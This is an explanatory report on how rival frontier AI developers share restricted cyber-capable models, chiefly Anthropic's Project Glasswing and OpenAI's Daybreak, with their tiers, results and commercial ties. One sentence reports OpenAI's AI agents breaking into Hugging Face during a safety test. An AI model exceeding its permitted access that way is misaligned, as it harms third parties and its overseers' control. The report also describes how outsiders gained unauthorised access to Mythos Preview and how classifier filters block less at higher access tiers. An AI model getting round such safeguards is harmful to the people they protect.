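# How rival frontier AI developers share access to their most capable models and protect them together

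## The companies, what they compete for and what they have in common

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. There are only a handful, most of them American, and they sell to many of the same customers. Since 2025, some have also cooperated by letting competitors use models unavailable to the public, passing on warnings about attacks, testing each other's systems or beginning to plan common standards. The same firms also have large commercial deals with one another, which sometimes makes it hard to tell cooperation on safety from ordinary business.

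### The companies

Five American firms and several Chinese ones train models at or near the frontier. Larger technology firms supply them with computing power, resell their models to businesses, or make widely used devices and software.

| Company | What it sells |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Claude models, mostly to businesses |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT to consumers, and the GPT models to businesses and software developers |
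| Google | Search advertising, phone software and cloud computing, along with its Gemini models |
| Meta | Advertising on Facebook and Instagram, where its own AI models also run |
| SpaceXAI | The Grok models |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax (China) | Chatbots and cheap access to models, many of which anyone can download |
| Microsoft | Windows, office software and cloud computing |
| Amazon | Online retail and cloud computing, the latter through Amazon Web Services |
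| Apple | Phones and computers, with their operating systems |
| Nvidia | The chips on which most AI models train and run |

SpaceXAI is a new name for xAI, the maker of Grok. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, now owns xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

The categories of developer and supplier overlap. Google is clearly both, and Amazon and Microsoft train their own models while selling other companies' models. Businesses can buy both Claude and GPT models through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*.

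Anthropic is the developer most entangled with its rivals, or at least the one whose ties are easiest to see, because it had to disclose them before its stock market listing in November 2026. It told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Sales through cloud providers' marketplaces made up about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic expected Amazon to own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% after the listing, so Google profits when Claude does well against Gemini. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the partners' shares carry no ordinary votes.

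Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. Both figures are in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change over time. In April 2026, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member and interim director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave Gemini 3, GPT-5.4, Claude 4.7 and Grok 4 as examples in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). By October, Anthropic was already offering Claude Opus 5.5.

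The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry non-profit through which six large developers share safety and security information. Its founding statement, still available as Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, originally defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this definition excludes every existing model. The wording matters because a standard for frontier models binds only the firms that have one. The Chinese financial journalist 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relayed a report that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments under one planned set of standards.

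A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Toner puts the file for a leading model at several terabytes, which makes it awkward but possible to smuggle out of a company's network. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the file private. Customers send in text and get an answer back, usually through an application programming interface (API), a standard way for one program to call on another. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download, alter and run it.

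A developer can share a model and later withdraw access only if it keeps the weights closed. It can then let a rival use the model, log what the rival's engineers do with it, and cut them off days later. Once a developer has published the weights online, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

Developers use that control in a limited release, giving a model to chosen organisations, called early-access partners, and withholding it from the public. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of them within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Whoever finds such a flaw first can report it or use it to break in, so it matters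 a good deal who gets the model early.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Google researchers developed the original form in 2015 for image and speech recognition. With today's language models, it mostly means prompting the teacher many times and training the student on its answers. Developers routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Academics also distil commercial models, and the companies largely accept this as long as nobody is building a competing product.

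In adversarial distillation, a company gathers another developer's outputs at scale, against the terms of service, and trains a rival model on them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported such campaigns by Chinese firms, and Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Distillation yields less than stealing a model's weights, which gives the thief the whole model. It only lets a company speed up or skip some stages of training its own. Toner told the senators that the evidence of Chinese distillation was strong, but that public information did not show how much the Chinese firms gained from it.

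### What they race for

The most visible contest is for business customers, who bring in around 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reported that the number spending more than $1 million a year with Anthropic doubled between February and early April 2026, to over 1,000. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX but warned that its position could be fleeting, since Google was about to raise $80 billion for its own AI buildout. By October, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had reviewed Anthropic's listing documents. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he judged that the company had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, though its revenue still grew by 45% in that period.

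Computing power is scarcer than customers, and the competitors buy it from one another. Futurum listed agreements that would give Anthropic up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, another five from Google and the chip company Broadcom, and the use of SpaceX's processors. (A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt.) Mowshowitz put Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expected the company to need more.

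The firms also compete for staff, and researchers who change jobs often take algorithmic secrets with them. Toner uses this term for unpublished insights into how to design and train a model, which may be only a sentence long. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had earlier worked at OpenAI (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

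The companies' commercial contest rests on a technical one over the lead, meaning the time between one developer reaching a capability and the next one matching it. A short lead produces race dynamics, in which each developer feels pressure to move faster or take more risk because others might get ahead. Anthropic has been fairly open with investors about this. As Mowshowitz reads its filing, the core of the company's business plan is to have AI systems improve their own successors, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

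### What hurts all of them

Some losses spread beyond the company that suffers them first, and flaws in shared software are the clearest example. The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, including those AI companies use. Mythos Preview found several flaws in the kernel and chained them together in a way that would let an attacker with an ordinary user's rights take complete control of a machine. The maintainers have since fixed them. If a criminal had found the same chain, it could in principle have been used against Google or OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and no competitor stood to gain from leaving it open. Anthropic argued at the time that no single organisation could solve such problems alone. The way software is built supports that claim in this case, although a company announcing a partnership would be expected to make it.

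The companies have a real but only partial common interest in preventing model theft. The thief gets a frontier model without the research team, the months of work or the cost of training, and can modify it at will. Other developers then face a competitor with very low costs, and everyone faces a possible attacker with highly capable tools. But the victim loses far more than anyone else, and a rival that had fallen behind might welcome a reduction in the victim's lead. The common interest is stronger where the companies depend on the same supplier. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a major provider of training datasets to leading American developers. Earlier thefts had each affected one company. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages, and in January 2026 a court convicted a former Google employee, Linwei Ding, of taking confidential files, many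 of them about Google's AI chips.

A public disaster involving one company's AI could also hurt the others. In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, said that people do not tolerate crashes of commercial aircraft but do tolerate significant failures of AI. If that tolerance ran out, the new rules and loss of trust would probably affect careful developers as well as careless ones.

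Something like this happened on a small scale in 2026. During a safety test, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models and code. Coxon then resigned from Anthropic in September. Although each event concerned a single developer, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all agreed publicly within days of the resignation that AI development needed to slow down. The wider industry did not share this view. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the predictions of catastrophe irresponsible. Nvidia sells chips to most of the competitors, so it has less to gain from a slowdown than they might.

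### Four things that rivals could share

A developer that wants to limit these shared losses can offer its competitors access to a model, information about threats, test results, or restraint. Each requires the developer to give up something different.

Access to a model is the easiest to ration because the developer chooses the partners, sets the price and can end the arrangement. The risk is that a competitor's engineers learn what the model can do and get useful work out of it well before the public does.

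A developer that shares information about a threat still has that information. A warning about a new jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) is easy to pass on, and it protects more people as more firms hear it. But the warning may also reveal a weakness in the sender's own product, and some of the details that make it useful may be commercially sensitive. Frontier Model Forum (2026) concluded that developers need clearer frameworks and legal protection to share such information responsibly. It also recommended bringing in people from cybersecurity, where sharing threat intelligence is a more mature practice.

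Test results record what a model can do and how it fails, for example whether it gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Toner complained that companies disclose these results when and how it suits them. In her view, the results overlap very little with trade secrets, so developers could disclose most of them in a suitable form without harming their competitiveness. She was thinking mainly of disclosure to governments and the public. Sharing results with competitors is more sensitive, because a company could use a list of a rival model's failures to promote its own model.

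Restraint means holding back from something profitable, such as a release or a training run. Unlike the others, it achieves little when only one firm does it, because that firm falls behind and the danger continues at the firms that carry on. Each developer would do best if the others slowed down and it did not, so each has reason to doubt the others' promises. Anthropic, for example, says it will admit outside evaluators to its offices whatever its rivals do, but Mowshowitz took the listing documents to mean that it will slow down only if the whole industry does.

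Competition authorities may also see an agreement to slow down as an agreement to restrict supply. Some in the industry have therefore raised the idea of an antitrust exemption, a statutory rule that certain cooperation between competitors does not break competition law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said his company does not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. The chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, has accused the dominant American labs of forming a cartel in the name of safety.

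### Chronology

- **July 2023:** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, in a joint announcement that Anthropic (2023) published on the 26th.
- **March 2025:** The Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about threats, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic began Project Glasswing, the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview to partners that included Google, Microsoft and Amazon.
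- **September 2026:** OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times reported.

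## How a limited release to rivals works

Project Glasswing is the best-documented limited release that includes competitors. Anthropic set the terms and chose the participants. It has since published enough figures that outsiders can dispute them.

### What Anthropic saw in the model

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its skill at breaking into software to its broader strength in coding and reasoning. If that is right, any rival that trains a model equally good at coding will also have one equally good at hacking. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

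One flaw the model found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security and used to run firewalls, for 27 years. It let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, which many programs use to encode and decode video, for 16 years. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers of both projects had fixed the flaws before Anthropic described them.

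An attacker who has found a flaw still needs an exploit, a working method of using it. Mythos Preview improved most at this step. In Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working exploits, against two for the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The 181 are successful attempts, so the same flaw can be counted more than once.

The gain in finding flaws was smaller but still substantial. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Anthropic relayed both results in May.

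In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) called the launch "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. Anthropic accepts that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, but claims that Mythos Preview is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them. The Firefox exploits are therefore better evidence for holding the model back than any count of bugs, although they come from Anthropic's own tests.

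### Who got in, and on what terms

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software (code that anyone can read and reuse). Of these, Google competes with Anthropic most directly. OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI were not on the list.

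Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

They received access for defensive work. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in their own code, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure the devices on their networks, and run penetration tests, which are rehearsed attacks carried out with permission. The further 40 could scan open-source code as well as their own.

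Limits on what a general-purpose model may be used for are hard to enforce. An engineer who can ask Mythos Preview to check code can usually also ask it to write new code, and Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it would tell the two uses apart. This hardly matters for a bank, but Google trains a competing model and could benefit considerably from using Mythos Preview to write code.

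Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, which it expected to cover substantial use during the preview. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. A token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word. Participants could reach the model through Anthropic's own service or through cloud services from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source groups, of which $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two security projects and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

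In return, partners needed only to share information and best practices with one another "to the extent they're able", which leaves each company to judge what it can pass on. Anthropic made a firmer commitment to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on the fixes it could disclose. It also planned to work with security organisations on recommendations for reporting and patching flaws.

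The loose duty to share matters less for flaws in open-source code than for flaws in private code. If Google finds a flaw in Linux and the maintainers repair it, Microsoft gets the repaired version even if the two companies never communicate. If Google finds a flaw in a partner's private code, its competitors benefit from the repair only if they use the product, and they don't learn how Google found the flaw.

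### What the search turned up

Anthropic published its first results on May 22, halfway through the 90 days. The results covered much of what it had promised, including lessons learned and counts of fixes, but described few individual flaws. By convention, someone who finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch if one is released sooner, so that users can update before attackers read about it.

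By then Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical in severity. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged that the model had a lower false alarm rate than human testers. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

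These figures all come from companies describing their own private code. The open-source results are easier to check because Anthropic hired outside security firms to review them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent firms, examined 1,752 of the flaws rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 (91%) were real and agreed that 1,094 (62%) were serious.

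One confirmed flaw was in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificates that browsers use to check that a bank's or email provider's site is genuine. The maintainers have since patched it.

The largest count came in October, when Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing partners had verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July and that Anthropic's own open-source scanning had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total had so far been rated high or critical. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that the data came from a survey of only some partners and that the true impact was probably at least five times higher.

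That multiplication may exaggerate the total, because the partners that answered the survey may well be the ones that used the model most. The 129,000 figure also counts flaws that partners verified, whether or not they repaired them.

### Whether patching kept up

In open-source software, it did not. Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the flaws it has reported to open-source maintainers. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May 22 totals to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gave newer totals for November 2.

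| Open-source flaws of all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws flagged by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Patches rose more than sixfold in those five months while reports roughly tripled, so maintainers were getting faster, but the backlog still tripled. Some of the backlog may need no patch, because Anthropic sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without an outside check and warns that these may contain false alarms. Outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws by November, and had confirmed 6,009.

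In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because most reports were still within the 90-day window and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. It also admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they were already dealing with large numbers of poor bug reports written with AI. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. By November, the 90-day window had passed for most of the early reports.

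Companies that own their code have fixed flaws much faster. Mozilla fixed all 271 of its Firefox flaws. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sells to businesses, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks using a weaker public model. Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems by late November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The large firms in Glasswing, including Anthropic's rivals, have therefore probably gained more from it than the volunteer projects they all rely on.

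Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, thinks even the official totals make the project look more successful than it is. Besides the dashboard, Anthropic publishes a ledger of individual findings. Each entry has a coded fingerprint, which lets outsiders check that the details Anthropic later reveals match what it originally recorded. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity counted only 217 ledger entries marked as fixed, compared with 629 on the dashboard. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported the lower number to a wider audience.

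The two records also differed in September, when the dashboard listed 421 patches and the ledger listed 202. The ledger may lag because Anthropic updates it in occasional batches and withholds a project's name until its disclosure window closes, but this is a guess. The difference matters little, since even by the higher count only about one in eight reported flaws has a patch.

Garrity's complaints about quality are harder to dismiss. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% of the same findings those ratings. Anthropic also puts its rate of true findings at 94.2%, but its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this share includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Duplicate reports are of no use to maintainers. In November, Anthropic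 lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reported findings duplicated its own earlier ones.

The developers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had a worse experience with OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched in October for projects that ask to be scanned. Of 34 published reports, they rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor, and had yet to decide on nine.

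VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and knew of attackers using only two of them. Garrity also takes these figures as a sign that the danger was overblown, but the argument is weaker. A project that finds flaws before attackers do should produce a list of flaws that attackers have not used, so the low number could mean either that Glasswing has mostly found harmless bugs or that its defence has mostly worked.

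Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" when it began a broader security effort on October 8. It plans to shorten the disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days from January 2027. In May it reported that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, so 30 days is enough for a maintainer who can start at once, but the details could become public before a maintainer with a long queue finishes the repair.

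### From one partnership to three tiers

The programme grew quickly while this backlog built up. On June 2, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, extending the programme to the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors. It chose them mainly by how much damage an attack on their code could do, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

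Anthropic meanwhile looked for ways to spread the benefits without releasing the model itself. It publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of the same class of model that blocks security work with both defensive and offensive uses. In August it made Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, available through other products. Claude Security customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they could not ask the model questions. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access and can try to steer the model towards harm.

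This division makes sense because a hospital needs the repair and has no use for a model that can write exploits. A large software company with its own security researchers gets much more from direct access, but an attacker who broke into the company's account would too.

On October 6, Anthropic reorganised direct access around its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously given approved security professionals looser safeguards on weaker models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Existing Glasswing members moved to the highest tier, Specialized Access. The conditions below are from Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

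| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming suspected flaws | Authorised test attacks, developing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
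| Vetting | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also evidence of a real security programme and qualified testers | In-depth review together with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Applicants for Red Team Access must provide fairly concrete evidence. A company's in-house team can submit, for example, a recognised security certificate and a redacted report of an earlier test. A small testing firm needs at least two testers with professional qualifications and a year-old business registration. Applicants for the upper tiers must also confirm that they use company-controlled devices, restrict outgoing network traffic and run background checks on staff.

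These conditions concern an applicant's security work and its own defences, not whether it competes with Anthropic, so a rival developer can qualify on the same grounds as a bank. The developer needs separate permission to use the access on behalf of its customers. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Every tier forbids extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage. The tiers differ in how much their classifiers block. Classifiers are filters that screen users' requests and stop dangerous work. The Hacker News reported how they performed with Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cyberattack tasks. For users without approval, the filters blocked every task at the first request. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 of the 50. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed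 34, the same number as with no safeguards.

On that test, the filters provide most of the protection in the lowest tier and none in the middle one. Once a company has Red Team Access, Anthropic relies on its own monitoring, on having picked an honest applicant, and on that applicant keeping its accounts secure. For the monitoring, Anthropic requires most participants to let it keep records of their use.

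The requirement affects how Anthropic's rivals can offer its security models. Google, a Glasswing member, sells them through its cloud, but customers must turn on data sharing with Anthropic to use any of the three tiers there. This gives Anthropic data on how Google's customers use the models. Amazon's main service for AI models, Bedrock, can't offer the programme until Anthropic finishes a system that lets eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control.

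### OpenAI's version

OpenAI has a similar scheme called Daybreak. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that the two companies were converging on selective access, which lets them sell their most dangerous capabilities while controlling who gets them. It also gives them a say in which security firms can use the best tools. Later that summer, OpenAI divided Daybreak into Blue and Red tiers and offered approved users a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

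Anthropic and OpenAI differ mainly in what approved users receive. Anthropic mostly gives them its general models with weaker filters, whereas OpenAI also trains separate models for security work. The latest, GPT-6 Cyber, appeared on November 5. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Such training could help where filters can't, since a filter that lets a penetration tester attack one system may not detect that the next system belongs to someone else.

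OpenAI handles its general models much as Anthropic handled Fable 5. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach "Critical", the top level of its cybersecurity risk scale. It limited the released version to defensive uses and opened the advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, as ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) reported.

OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes this to concern that the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. The entry conditions resemble those of Anthropic's upper tiers. TrustList's software directory entry, *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), lists them as Daybreak Red membership, further approval for this model, and company-managed logins with multi-factor authentication.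 All Daybreak Red members are due to get the model later. It costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, 20% less than Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's Glasswing began as a named coalition that included a direct competitor. Daybreak looks more like a product that organisations must qualify to use, and Glasswing has come to look more like that since October. Both companies now admit organisations mainly by application, and a rival's engineers would get access in much the same way as anyone else's.

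### Outsiders on the first day

A handful of people in a private online forum began using Mythos Preview without authorization on April 7, the day Anthropic announced the limited release. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's story two weeks later. Bloomberg had seen documentation and spoken to a person familiar with the matter. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web.

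A group of outsiders got past Anthropic's restrictions on the model without a sophisticated attack. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked as a contractor for Anthropic and that the group guessed where the model was hosted from what it knew of Anthropic's past practices. Some of that knowledge came from data stolen from Mercor, a supplier that AI developers share.

According to Bloomberg, the group had used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems, and it had found no evidence that its own systems were affected. Tech Brew (2026) questioned how well a limited release works as a precaution.

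The harm seems to have been small, and nobody reported that the group had taken the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. But the incident casts doubt on how much control a developer keeps over a closed-weight model once it shares access. According to Fortune, the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, two weeks after the group got in, so Anthropic had either not noticed or not yet managed to act.

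Each additional partner gives outsiders another possible route to the model. Suppose, for illustration, that each partner has a 1% chance of leaking access in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 39% with 50 partners and about 87% with 200, roughly the number in Glasswing after June. Better security at each partner lowers these odds, and the conditions Anthropic set in October, such as capped user numbers and company-controlled devices, should help.

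However, those conditions bind only the organisations that apply for access. The forum gained access through a contractor and a vendor that Anthropic had chosen for itself.

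## Why a developer gives its competitors access

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public but gave Google and other competitors access to it. A motive that explains one of these decisions may not explain the other. Fear of copying, for example, is a good reason to withhold a model from the public, but it is an even stronger reason to withhold it from Google, which trains Gemini. The other likely motives are security, commerce, publicity and a shortage of computing power, and each would have affected Anthropic's later actions differently.

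### Security

Only Microsoft can repair a flaw in Windows, no matter who finds it. The same is true of Apple and the iPhone's software, and of Google and most of the code in its data centres. If Anthropic had denied access to every competitor, it would have excluded some of the companies with the most code to defend.

This is a reason to tell competitors about flaws, but not in itself a reason to give them the model. Anthropic could have searched their products itself and sent them reports, as it does for open-source projects. But Google would be unlikely to send a rival its private source code to inspect, and the backlog in open-source software shows how slowly reported flaws get fixed. Engineers who run the model on their own code can confirm a flaw and fix it on the same day. Claude Security later provided an option between sending reports and sharing the model, but it did not run on a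 Mythos model until August.

If security was the main motive, Anthropic should have chosen partners by how many people depend on their software, including some with nothing to offer in return, and widened access as its safeguards improved. It largely did both. The non-profit Linux Foundation was among the launch partners. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), open-source maintainers and companies critical to the internet had priority for access.

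Anthropic announced in April that it would try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model, with the aim of eventually releasing Mythos-class models at scale. Two months later it released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but sends risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that the filters would catch some legitimate work.

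Anthropic had a selfish interest in its partners' security too. Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a serious flaw in their systems could expose Claude's weights.

This explanation fits Meta badly. Billions of people use Meta's apps, yet neither Meta nor OpenAI was on the launch list, and there is no public sign that either has joined since. Their absence is weak evidence that Anthropic excluded them, because it did not name the 40 or so other organisations it admitted in April, and either company has been able to apply since October. OpenAI also had less need of the model, because in February it had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had directly trained to find software vulnerabilities (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*).

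### Commerce

At least five of the eleven launch partners finance Anthropic or supply its computing power: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. Some of the deals came within two weeks of the launch. *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates an agreement with Google and Broadcom on Google's AI chips (TPUs) to April 6, the day before Anthropic announced Glasswing. Amazon invested another $5 billion on April 20. Broadcom's promise to finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent took effect on March 31, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

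Anthropic's listing documents contain most of what outsiders know about these ties. The table draws on two analyses of those documents, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The $18 billion figure for Amazon comes from Amazon's quarterly report, and the information on Microsoft's investment comes from *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

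| Competitor | Money for Anthropic | Anthropic's promised spending | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $10 billion under a March 2026 agreement, up to $20 billion more on conditions | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | $18 billion by June 30, 2026, up to $15 billion more on conditions | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
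| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion, committed November 2025 | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to mid-2033 | After such a breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | None reported | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after first periods ending in January and March 2027 |

The three cloud minimums total $276.2 billion, about 31% of the $895.4 billion in computing and infrastructure that Anthropic has contracted for. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic had pledged "at least" $389.9 billion to the four companies. That total matches the October figures only if it includes the maximum Anthropic might pay SpaceXAI, so it isn't a minimum.

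OpenAI has similar ties. It committed $250 billion to Microsoft's cloud in October 2025, and Amazon holds $248 billion in contracts from OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). OpenAI has made no public filing, so outsiders know much less about what it owes and when it could leave these contracts.

Google's commercial ties to Anthropic largely explain why it was on the launch list. Google owns a large share of Anthropic, rents it computers and sells Anthropic's models. It also hosted Mythos Preview for other participants from the first day. Denying Google's security engineers access to a model that ran in Google's data centres would have offered little protection and annoyed a company Anthropic depends on.

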